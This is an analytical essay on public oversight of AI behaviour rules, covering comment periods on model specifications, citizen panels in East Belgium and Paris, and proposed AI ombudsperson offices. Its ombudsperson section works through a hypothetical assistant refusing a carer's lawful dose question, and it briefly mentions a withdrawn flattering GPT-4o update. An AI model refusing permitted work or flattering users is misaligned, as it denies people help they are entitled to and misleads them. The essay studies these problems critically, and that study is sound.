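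Participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the new wording expressed what they had meant. A comment period on the draft would have let them check. This would have been feasible, because participants in OpenAI's earlier pilots had reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior. OpenAI did publish participants' responses as a dataset and give reasons for the main refusals, which partly serves as a published reply.

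OpenAI was also less likely to adopt a change the more authority the rule had in the Spec. Users and businesses can override defaults, such as the model's tone, but they can only object to the highest rules. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that individuals cannot change for themselves. OpenAI has a reason for caution, since many of these rules guard against catastrophic harm, but it would be more defensible to require stronger evidence for changing them and to publish what that evidence would have to be.

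### Microsoft's consultation and Anthropic's feedback

Microsoft has come closer to the first half of notice and comment. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), published on September 14, opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for the company's own MAI models. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes prohibitions that neither users nor operators can override. For instance, the models may not help with a cyberattack or resist correction or shutdown by authorized people. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must follow limits at least as strict. The ban on cyberattacks extends to exploit code, which security staff also use to test their own systems, so outside specialists might well notice problems that the drafters missed.

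The consultation was due to run for six weeks, until late October. Microsoft plans to use the comments to revise the code, and to have the revised code guide model development from 2027. Gibson reports no promise to publish or answer the comments. If Microsoft does neither, a security researcher who objected to the wording on exploit code will not know whether the company rejected the objection or never read it. Microsoft would also have to consult the public on later revisions for this to become continuing oversight.

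The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models shows that rules about AI can go through repeated rounds of public comment, though the code covers developers' legal obligations and not how a chatbot should answer. Independent experts drafted it. When the European Commission opened the first consultation in summer 2024, industry groups complained that six weeks over the holidays was too short, and the Commission added two more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The experts used the responses and a workshop with developers to write a first draft, then took it to four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). By the time of the AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the first consultation had brought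 in 427 submissions. Surveys on the first two drafts, which let people comment on how the drafters had used earlier comments, had drawn 354 and 336.

Anthropic takes feedback in a looser way. It said in its announcement that it published Claude's constitution partly to get useful feedback. SiliconANGLE reports that customers can compare an answer with the text and tell the company if the two do not match. The text also gives them concrete cases to argue about. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes one in which Claude should tell people which household chemicals form a dangerous gas when mixed, but hesitate if someone asks how to make such a gas at home.

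Anthropic also hoped that outsiders would form a community to criticize documents like the constitution. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues offered such criticism for the Integrity Institute in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, which recommends that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A notice-and-comment process would require Anthropic to adopt this suggestion or explain why not. The company currently has no such obligation, and it appears to have held no formal comment round on the constitution.

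A formal procedure could make a new document harder to improve. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the constitution difficult to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change rapidly. This is a good argument against requiring a supermajority or a public vote, but a weaker one against a comment period, which takes some weeks and staff time but leaves the decision with the company.

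### Fake comments and missing commenters

An open comment period also attracts people who want to flood it with comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received nearly 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments, many in the names of real people who had not consented. A college student who opposed the repeal had used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

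Numbers like these would have ruined a vote, but they do much less damage where the agency has to answer arguments, because a million copies of an argument need only one answer. Later events support this. After the FCC repealed the rules, a federal appeals court in 2019 upheld most of its decision but sent part of it back, partly because the agency had not dealt with concerns about public safety. Santa Clara County in California had pointed out that its emergency services depend on fast internet connections. The agency reconsidered, answered the county's concerns and kept the repeal.

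Language models make part of this defense harder because they can write a million comments that all differ. Staff would have to group comments by argument instead of wording, and at that volume they would need a model to do the sorting. OpenAI's automated method missed the point about suicidal intent, which suggests that a sorting model could also miss an unusual comment that matters. People could check a random sample of the comments the model had filed as repeats. If 2,000 comments out of a million made a new point and the model had wrongly filed them all as repeats, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about six of them. The sample would almost certainly miss a point that only one clerk had made.

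Invented evidence is a more serious problem than invented opinions. A thousand false reports that an assistant misled voters could lead a developer to change a sound rule. Before relying on such a report, the developer can ask for the conversation and try to reproduce the behavior. It could also require commenters to prove their identity, but this would deter people who fear their government or employer, and it would give the company a list of its critics. A reasonable compromise is to accept anonymous arguments, which readers can assess on their merits, and to require verification only for claims of personal experience that would influence the decision.

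Even honest commenters are self-selected. They have spare time and strong views, and often an employer who pays them to write. Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) analyzed more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to change final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. The well-organized commenters on a model specification would probably include business customers and advocacy groups, while someone who asks the model about bus fares would never hear of the draft.

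Recruiting participants, as OpenAI did, reduces this bias but does not remove it. Recruited participants can show how common a preference is, while open comments can reveal a fact or argument that nobody had thought to ask about. A developer could use both methods by showing the marked-up draft and example answers to a recruited sample during the comment period. Unlike the members of a citizen panel, neither group has to reason with people who disagree.

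### Changes that cannot wait

Some changes cannot wait ten weeks for public review. A comment period before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update would only have kept that version in use longer. US agencies may skip advance notice for good cause, such as when delay would endanger the public, and they often issue these rules at once and take comments afterwards. A developer could likewise correct the model immediately, publish its reasons within a few days, and then invite comments.

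Exceptions like this tend to grow. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, citing good cause or other grounds. An emergency change should therefore expire after, say, 90 days unless the developer has completed an ordinary round of review by then. If the change closes a loophole that attackers are using, the developer can at first publish only a general description and release the exact wording once it is safe.

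A developer could also avoid the procedure without declaring an emergency, by changing the system prompt instead of the specification. In the invented case, one new line in the prompt would make the assistant start naming candidates, even though the published rule would still forbid it. The duty to consult should therefore apply to any change that the developer expects to alter how the model handles a subject in the specification, wherever the developer makes it. The developer would need to hold a comment period before rewriting an instruction about elections, but not before fixing a typo.

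## Permanent citizen panels

Members of a citizen panel, unlike commenters, have to work out a common position. Organizers choose them by lottery, a method called sortition. The members hear evidence, deliberate, and then decide or advise. Most panels dissolve after taking up one question. A permanent panel keeps its powers and records while its members change, so a later group can revisit an earlier group's decisions.

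No AI developer appears to have given a permanent citizen panel a role in its policy on model behavior. The best-documented permanent panels advise governments. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament, created one by law in February 2019, and the city of Paris followed in October 2021.

### Seats and terms

In East Belgium, a Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses topics, convenes a separate citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 members for each one, and tracks what politicians do with the results. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that assembly members are drawn by lot from citizens over 16 who hold no public office, and that anyone selected may decline. Council members are drawn by lot from former assembly members, so they have all completed a full deliberation. Under the original rules, set out in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien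 Model*, they served for 18 months and met monthly. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), who have observed the system since its conception, report in their review *The Ostbelgien Model* that a third of the Council now changes after each assembly. Newcomers therefore serve alongside members who served during the previous assembly.

Paris has a single panel of 100 members and replaces all of them at the end of each cycle. The first group served from November 2021 to March 2023, and later groups have served for about a year. Since the second group, 80 members have come from the electoral rolls, 15 have been residents with non-EU citizenship, and five have been 16 or 17 years old, according to *Paris*, by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie. The selection also takes account of gender, age, education and district. The seats reserved for non-EU citizens include people the city governs who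 cannot vote for its council. An AI panel could similarly reserve seats for non-users.

A lottery decides only who receives an invitation. Paris invited 10,000 registered voters for its first cohort and filled the seats from those who expressed interest. Quotas can correct for differences in age or district, but not for volunteers' greater interest in public meetings. This bias could be more serious on an AI panel, because people who distrust chatbots may ignore the invitation. Organizers could ask everyone who accepts how often they use AI and what they think of it, then set quotas based on the answers.

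### Who picks the question

In 2019 the East Belgian Council asked the public for topics and received 23 suggestions. It dropped ten that were outside the region's powers or concerned only one place or one person's experience. Only two of the other 13, on care workers and inclusive education, reached the required 100 signatures (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024, *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*). Parliament later abolished the signature requirement, but at least one topic must now come from parliament's leadership, though the regional broadcaster BRF reported that the Council may choose among three proposals. Velghe and colleagues see a benefit if citizens' advice arrives before politicians make up their minds, and also want observers to watch how much control parliament takes.

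The executive in Paris has kept more control over the topics its panel considers. It let the second cohort of members choose between policing, homelessness and advertising in public spaces for one of their two working groups, and they chose homelessness. The other group picked its own subject, planting gardens in city streets.

An organizer can strongly influence a panel by choosing the shortlist of topics. A developer that set the whole agenda could ask its panel every year about humor and formality and never about political persuasion. The members might deliberate well and still have no influence on anything people outside the company worry about. East Belgium's mixed arrangement seems the better model for AI. The developer could request advice on a change it is planning, but the panel would also take topics from the public and have the right to choose one the developer would prefer to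 avoid.

### What members need to know

Members of East Belgium's first two assemblies lacked some of the knowledge they needed, but the gap was narrower than suggested by the common objection that ordinary people lack the expertise for citizen panels. Gebauer and colleagues attended the meetings and found that nobody had briefed members on existing law and policy, or on the region's powers within Belgium's federal system. Members then recommended several things that already existed and others that the region had no power to do, such as making individuals' records easier to access. The Council responded by giving later assemblies an information brochure at the start and increasing the number of participants.

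Paris gives its members more, including rights to question the executive and city staff, hear outside experts, request documents and evaluation data, and visit sites (Ville de Paris, 2023). The homelessness group heard more than 30 witnesses and made seven visits. The third class, which studied how residents could share in the city's decisions, held 44 hearings. Its own draft resolution, *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (Assemblée citoyenne de Paris, 2025), lists seven academics, 16 city employees and four elected politicians of different political leanings among those heard.

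For an AI panel, the equivalent of existing law is the current model specification and what the developer has already tried. Members who didn't know that a deployer may switch off balanced answers would waste a weekend recommending balance for everyone. They don't need to understand the mathematics of training, but someone has to tell them that rewriting a sentence of the specification may change a model's behavior only partly, or with side effects. The developer's engineers know this best but have an interest in the outcome, so members should be able to call critics and choose some of the witnesses themselves.

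### Reaching a decision

East Belgium's first assembly met for four full days with a professional facilitator. A few members drafted the recommendations between the second and third meetings. Gebauer and colleagues saw little substantive change after that, even when the assembly tested the draft on two experts. The drafters can therefore shape the result more than anyone who speaks later, so an organizer could reasonably choose them by lot too.

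Assemblies there usually decide by consensus, which can make members too reluctant to reject each other's proposals. The second assembly, on inclusive education, met during the pandemic and lost participants. The remaining members did not want to delete their colleagues' contributions, even preliminary ones, and sent parliament 31 recommendations. Parliament refused nine. Voting on each recommendation might have produced a shorter and stronger list, though it would have been less polite.

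The permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris drafts text that the city council can adopt. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes the process through an interview with Elian Belon, the assembly's general secretary. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, and its founder helped design this one. Forty members of the assembly's homelessness group agreed on 43 recommendations. They went through the list with city officials, asking what was possible and by when, and merged or dropped some, leaving 20 measures. The full assembly approved the bill unanimously, and the city council adopted it in July 2024.

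This step helps explain why the bill passed, but it also lets officials talk members out of ideas. A developer's staff would have the same influence over a panel that recommended new wording for a specification, because they would tell the panel what the company can train. If the panel published its original list beside the final one, with a reason for every deletion, outsiders could tell whether an idea was dropped for technical reasons or because the company disliked it.

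### What became of the proposals

East Belgium's law requires politicians to respond in public. Citizens present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee. Four to six weeks later, the committee and the responsible minister say what they intend to do, and they must justify each refusal. A third meeting a year after that deals with the results. In between, the Council puts questions to the committee and ministers, and its representatives have begun to sit in on committee meetings. Gebauer and colleagues sorted the official responses to the first two assemblies as follows:

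| Response | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All recommendations | 14 | 31 | 45 |

These figures measure declared support, since it was too early to judge delivery. Fewer than a fifth of the recommendations got through unchanged, and the "major changes" row includes some whose purpose politicians replaced. For instance, the care assembly wanted several forms of nursing training that students could easily move between. The government worried about the quality of training and said it had to consult Belgium's other language communities, so it instead offered easier entry for people who already had training in care. An AI developer could also accept a recommendation but change its aim while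 keeping the topic. The developer should therefore have to show the panel the new wording and ask whether it still does what the members wanted.

Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. They include scholarships for nursing students and an advisory board for people with disabilities. Mehr Demokratie campaigns for such panels, and its *45 ideas on the future of housing* acknowledges that there is no official breakdown of full and partial implementation. Mechtilde Neuens, who took part in the citizens' dialogue before she became a member of parliament, told BRF that politicians cannot carry out every recommendation, or always finish within the follow-up year.

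Paris has a better record of adoption, but adopted measures are not always carried out. The city publishes progress booklets that mark each measure as done, under way or not done. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) covers the first class, whose three motions the council adopted in March 2023. More than two years later, a plan for speech therapists to work in schools was on hold until the city could recruit one. The city's booklet on the second class reports that every district has set up a commission to coordinate help for people living on the street, as the bill proposed. The bill also called for at least 3,000 new places in emergency housing, but the two sites due to open in summer 2025 had room for about 130 people. Emergency housing is legally the national government's job, so the city had adopted a target that it could not reach alone. A developer that accepted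 a panel's rule for every product built on its model would similarly depend on deployers to carry it out.

In a paper on a possible permanent assembly, Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests including reasoned responses and citizen follow-up committees from the start. East Belgium shows what these can achieve over time. An assembly there proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. Other European school systems were introducing bans at about the same time, so the panels may not have been decisive. Still, citizens reopened an earlier recommendation and went further, which a panel that dissolved in 2022 could not have done.

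The main difficulty in copying this for AI is its slow pace. The sixth East Belgian assembly submitted its recommendations on November 19, 2024, and parliament adopted the final report on them on March 30, 2026, according to the official timeline in the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss IV*. OpenAI can revise its Model Spec several times in 16 months. A panel working at that pace could settle principles and later check whether the revisions respected them, but it could not approve each revision.

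### A council to choose AI constitutions

The most detailed plan for a permanent AI panel in one country is the People's AI Constitution Council, which the law scholar Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. The council would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans, representative of the country, who serve for two years. Before their term, they would spend three months learning the basics of AI and then current thinking on AI constitutions.

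The Council would select three constitutions written by others. Leading AI companies, a handful of research organizations, and members of the public who gather 100,000 electronic signatures could submit texts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, would check submissions for missing parts and undue risks and evaluate how models trained on each one perform. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The selection would stand for two years, after which the next Council could keep, amend or replace each text. If AI capabilities outgrew a constitution before then, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

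Choosing a text is easier than drafting one, and members could compare how models behave under each candidate before deciding. But they depend on what others submit, so if most of the serious candidates came from AI companies, the Council might do little more than approve what the companies already had. The public route guards against this, though collecting 100,000 signatures takes an organized campaign.

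The outcome would depend heavily on the voting rule, which Frazier leaves open. If each of 100 members votes for three texts and the top three win, 51 like-minded members can fill all three places. If each member has a single vote, any 26 who agree can secure a place for their text, because four texts cannot each get 26 of 100 votes. The second rule would give developers a real choice between different values, but it might also admit a constitution that 74 members dislike. Requiring each text to also win the approval of half the members would prevent this.

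CAISI has a lot of influence in this design because it would help compile the training material, assess the candidates, and decide when to call the members back. The East Belgian Council can open a topic without waiting for an official to declare that circumstances have changed, and Frazier's Council would be stronger with the same right. Staggered terms would also help, since otherwise all 100 members would leave at once and their successors would have to learn from files why the old Council rejected a text.

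The standing assembly proposed in Britain would cover a wider subject and have less power over companies. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a June 2026 report from Edinburgh recommending that the UK government establish a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event that spring with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. This was a meeting of stakeholders, so it shows that people who work with AI policy see a need for such a body, but it is weaker evidence of what a random sample of Britons would want. The report does cite a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The assembly would advise the government,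 so it could influence an assistant's defaults only if ministers or Parliament acted on its advice.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on studies in Montréal, proposes "deliberative cells" as the basic unit for overseeing AI systems that city planners use to judge or redesign public space. It combines them with purchasing rules that require a city to commission a system again after certain changes, which would give the cells a regular occasion to reopen a decision.

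Mushkani's experiments also suggest how a panel should report disagreement. He trained an image generator on residents' preferences about inclusive public spaces and asked people to compare its pictures with those of the original model. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favored the retrained model, 300 favored the original, and 1,100 were neutral. A developer could truthfully announce that 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference favored the new version, even though more than half of all judgments were neutral. In his other studies, structured discussion brought people closer on some criteria but did not remove disagreement, and he argues for recording what remains. A panel on AI behavior could record the size of the minority and its reasons with each recommendation, so that its successors know which decisions were close.

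### Trials on AI behavior

Several groups have asked panels how AI systems should behave, but each panel served for only one exercise. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum, an online deliberation with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations or seem human-like, as long as users know about it, but Meta was free to ignore the results.

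Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab later brought in more companies. Its *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The 503 participants came from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which people receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, and put questions to experts. Academics and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the material for balance and accuracy.

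Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. During deliberation they were open to these riskier uses if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses them. Stanford's account gives no figures for opinion before and after deliberation, so the size of any shift is unclear. The conditions are still useful, because one like "ask before you pay" is close to a rule that a developer could write down. A survey might have recorded only that people distrust agents with money.

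The account mentions no product that changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, which doesn't show that the forum influenced the company. Even a product that follows the participants' advice would prove little, because OpenAI's Operator agent was already asking users to confirm orders in January 2025. To show an effect, the companies would have had to publish their planned defaults before the forum and then report which ones they changed. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies. The series would be closer to standing oversight if that forum began with the companies' responses to the first.

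The Swiss technology institute EPFL ran a smaller and more independent exercise in the same month. With the University of Geneva and the organization Demoscan, it surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and convened 40 randomly selected people. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the participants produced 20 proposals centered on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organizers intend the report to guide policymakers and civil society. Their independence makes the proposals credible, but it also meant that no developer had agreed to respond and nobody was obliged to act on them.

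### Questions that suit a panel

Panels are best at questions about values, where members have to weigh one good against another and decide how much risk to accept. For example, in France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, the government set the goal of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and 150 randomly selected people worked out who should bear which burdens. Whether an AI assistant may name the candidate who best fits a user's priorities is also a question about values. Suppose engineers test the assistant and find that it misstates a candidate's position in two answers out of 100. Their technical skill gives them no special authority to decide whether that rate is acceptable a week before an election, which is a judgment about fairness and risk.

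A panel is poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults. When OpenAI accidentally shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, it needed staff who could trace the change through its systems, and consulting a panel of a hundred people that met one weekend a month would have slowed them down. If attackers could exploit the fault, briefing the panel could also spread the details. Members can still decide what should happen after a diagnosis, such as how soon a company must tell users that a model has become worse.

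A panel is too slow to handle an emergency, but it can set limits in advance on how the developer responds. For example, it might agree that the developer may withdraw a version or tighten a rule immediately but may not use an emergency to loosen one. Afterwards, the panel can examine whether the developer stayed within those limits and whether its reasons were sound. Ordinary citizens are nearly as well suited to this review as to setting the limits, because it compares the developer's conduct with a public standard. Panel members need a reliable technical account of what happened, and it should not come only from the developer.

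### Time, fatigue and cost

Serving on a standing panel is demanding for people with jobs and families. East Belgium first planned one to three assemblies a year. Staff and Council members could not follow up on several sets of recommendations at once, so parliament changed the law to provide for five assemblies in each five-year term, or about one a year. Paris cut its term from 16 months to roughly 12. It also divides the work among members, with 48 of the 100 members of the third class doing the workshop sessions for its resolution. Frazier's term of two years, plus three months of preparation, looks long by comparison. Some members would probably drop out, and those who stayed might be the ones with flexible jobs or an unusual interest in AI.

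Payment helps some people stay on a panel. Paris paid its panel members €48 per half-day, and the panel's third cohort recommended paying members of other bodies that the city chooses by lot (Ville de Paris, 2023). The cohort was worried about what it called the "always the same people" syndrome in public participation.

These payments are small. The homelessness bill took 16 half-day workshops, seven site visits, three drafting sessions and four meetings of the full assembly. If each of these counted as one paid half-day and everyone attended, the city owed its 40 working-group members about €50,000 and the full assembly another €19,000. Facilitators, researchers and permanent staff add to the cost, and a panel drawn from many countries would also need interpreters and perhaps travel. A large AI developer could easily afford this, although a panel that relied on the company's goodwill for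 its budget might hesitate to choose an awkward topic. Staff time is harder to limit, because every recommendation creates a year or more of follow-up work, as East Belgium found. A new AI panel would do better to take one question a year and follow up on its recommendations than to take four and lose track of them.

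## Ombudsperson offices for complaints about AI assistants

Ombudspersons are independent officials who investigate complaints against an organization and recommend remedies. Because their work starts from one person's complaint, an ombudsperson might be able to help someone whom an AI assistant recently treated badly, which a panel that takes one question a year cannot do. Sweden created the first such office in 1809 to check on the king's officials, and many countries now have ombudspersons for public services, banks or housing. No such office appears to exist for AI assistants.

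An ombudsperson can consider an individual's complaint and find a company's policy unfair, usually at no cost to the complainant. Most can only recommend a remedy, but some can do more. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, for instance, makes decisions that bind a firm once the customer accepts them. Courts also hear individual cases and issue binding rulings, but suing over a chatbot's answer would usually cost far more than the answer was worth. Regulators can fine a company, but they choose their priorities and may not pursue an individual complaint. A company's help desk is quick and free, but its staff apply the company's policy and cannot rule that it is unfair.

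### One refusal, from intake to remedy

Suppose an office did cover a widely used assistant. On a Sunday night, a man who looks after his elderly mother asks the assistant how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) she can safely take in a day, since her cold remedy also contains it. The assistant declines to discuss doses and tells him to see a doctor. Sharing this information is legal, and any pharmacist would do so. He eventually reaches a pharmacist by phone, and on Monday he complains to the office.

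At intake, a caseworker records the date, the app, the model's name, what the man asked, what response he received, and what he wants done. The man sends a copy of the conversation and allows the office to request the developer's records. Ombudspersons usually expect people to complain to the company first, and UK financial firms get up to eight weeks to reply. An AI office could keep this rule, but it should tell the developer on the first day to preserve the records and the model version, because both may be gone eight weeks later.

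The caseworker then decides whether the complaint is admissible. If the man had used a pharmacy chain's app, the chain might have told the model in its system prompt not to discuss doses. An office with authority only over developers would have to turn him away, so it should have authority over deployers too. It should also accept complaints from people who never used the assistant, such as people it makes false statements about. The office also needs a standard to judge by, and the obvious one is the developer's model specification. Under the specification in this case, the assistant should give general medical information unless the user shows signs of planning self-harm.

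Gathering evidence is the hardest stage. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get an answer on one try and a refusal on the next. If the assistant refuses this question 5% of the time, an investigator who asks it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing a refusal. It takes 59 tries to bring that chance below 5%. Each try also has to reproduce the system prompt, any memories the app had stored about the man, and everything he had said earlier in the conversation. The refusal might have been correct if, for example, he had written an hour earlier that he could not go on.

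The model may also have changed by the time anyone tests it. Appeals Centre Europe, a comparable body for social media, took 65 days on average to reach a decision, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI made and reversed its accidental change to GPT-5.2 Thinking in 25 days, so an investigator working at the Centre's pace would have tested a model that no longer had the fault. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story.

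Sometimes the developer has deleted its copy of a conversation, so the complainant holds the only record, and anyone can fake a screenshot. A developer could largely solve this problem by letting users download conversations with a digital signature, a code that lets others check that the text came from the developer's system and that nobody has altered it. The file should also state the model version.

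Suppose the caseworker repeats the man's question 200 times in its original context, gets 46 refusals, and sees no sign of self-harm in the conversation. The ombudsperson can find that the assistant broke the developer's rule and that it breaks the rule in about a quarter of cases like this one. If the specification had instead told the assistant to refuse all questions about doses, the ombudsperson could find that the assistant followed the rule but that the rule is unreasonable.

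The man's complaint is hard to remedy because he already has his answer. The developer could apologize, explain what happened and refund a month's subscription. Correcting the model's behavior for him alone would achieve almost nothing, since he may never ask again and the next carer would be just as likely to be refused. Individual remedies work better when the company can restore something, such as a suspended account, or can stop the assistant from repeating a false claim about a named person. For a refusal, an ombudsperson could more usefully recommend that the developer reduce the error, check that the fix does not lead the assistant to give too much information to people at risk of overdose, and report the results by a deadline. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) likewise treats repair after AI harm as a range of practices rather than a single event.

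### Proposals for an AI ombudsperson

The idea of an AI ombudsperson predates ChatGPT. In August 2022, *AI's Redress Problem* (Ogunleye, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommended ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. According to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*, they would be able to complain to the agency that oversees the system or go to court, and an ombudsman would act as an independent arbiter. The ombudsman would also keep a public collection of AI incidents, so that regulators could follow trends and companies could learn from each other's mistakes. Governments were already using AI to run benefit programs and detect fraud. An agency can pay a benefit that such a system wrongly stopped, but there is no equally simple remedy when an AI assistant refuses to answer.

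*Redress and Remedy*, by the digital rights group Masaar, calls for an independent AI ombudsman service and for companies to set up their own. An in-house ombudsperson could see the records of the carer's conversation within hours, but would be investigating their own employer.

Frazier (2026) makes a simpler proposal in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*. Americans would use an online portal to report their experiences with AI to state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. Ideally all 50 states would run it together, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General. Frazier wants the portal to ask for good and neutral experiences too, because people who complain may not be typical, and he wants staff to screen out fake reports. Attorneys general can sue companies, which ombudspersons generally cannot do. But the portal would mainly gather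 information for enforcement and lawmaking, so the carer's report might help reveal a pattern without leading to a decision on his complaint.

In March 2026, Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, proposed a federal AI ombudsman in a letter to the digital minister, the news site www1.ru reported. The proposal was not a bill that parliament could vote on. The ombudsman would consider complaints from people and organizations about decisions made with AI, help settle disputes before they reach court, and advise government bodies on using AI. The ombudsman would also analyze cases in which AI spread inaccurate information. An official who answers to the government could use that task to press developers into censoring answers, so an AI ombudsperson needs independence from ministers as well as from companies.

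In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) assess AI rules partly by asking where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the problem. All these proposals specify where to complain, but they are much vaguer about who could make a developer change its model. Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that this creates no enforceable right. An AI ombudsperson's office could have the same weakness if a law required developers to cooperate with it but let the office drop complaints without giving reasons.

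### What people in the EU can do now

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The complainant need not be a user or have suffered harm. This right has applied since August 2, 2026. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or a remedy.

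The complaint has to concern a breach of the Act. Provisions that already apply include bans on certain manipulative uses of AI and a duty to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. The Act does not require an assistant to answer a lawful medical question, so the carer would have no case. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate right to complain about its developer to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. People can also go to a data protection authority if an assistant misuses or misstates their personal data, as noyb did in Norway.

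The independent bodies that settle disputes between users and online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act are closer to an ombudsperson. National regulators certify them. They review platforms' decisions about posts and accounts, so they can't take a complaint about a chatbot's refusal, but their procedure would suit one. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, checks that a dispute is eligible, asks the platform for the content, and decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. Users pay nothing, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the platforms would fund the center through a fee for each case.

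From April 2025 to March 2026, the center received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. Its decisions in that period were as follows:

| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The center overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions in cases where its staff could see the content. Including default decisions would raise this to 88%, but those show only that the platforms failed to supply the evidence. The 59% does not measure how often platforms are wrong in general, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken. Stieffatre reported that the EU's dispute bodies together overturned 52% of platforms' decisions in more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025.

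Platforms comply with the center's decisions much less than these rates might lead readers to expect. They must engage with the center in good faith, but its decisions are not binding, and it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. The center reviewed more than 1,000 cases brought by three civil society groups and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, but it knew of only a handful in which the platform then complied. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. An AI office with the same powers would probably meet the same resistance. It would need a legal right to the developer's records, because a default decision in the carer's favor would not show whether the assistant was still refusing such questions.

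### Complaints written by AI

AI assistants already cause a different problem for existing complaint offices by making complaints much easier to write. The largest official figures come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies to the companies. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows complaints roughly doubling each year, from 1,657,600 in 2023 to 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025.

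The bureau believes language models and AI agents contributed to the increase by helping bad actors flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. But it shows only that the increase coincided with the use of these tools. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 88% of complaints in 2025 concerned credit reports. According to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026), the bureau also blames credit repair firms and social media influencers. AI may have increased the number of complaints that these businesses already had a reason to send.

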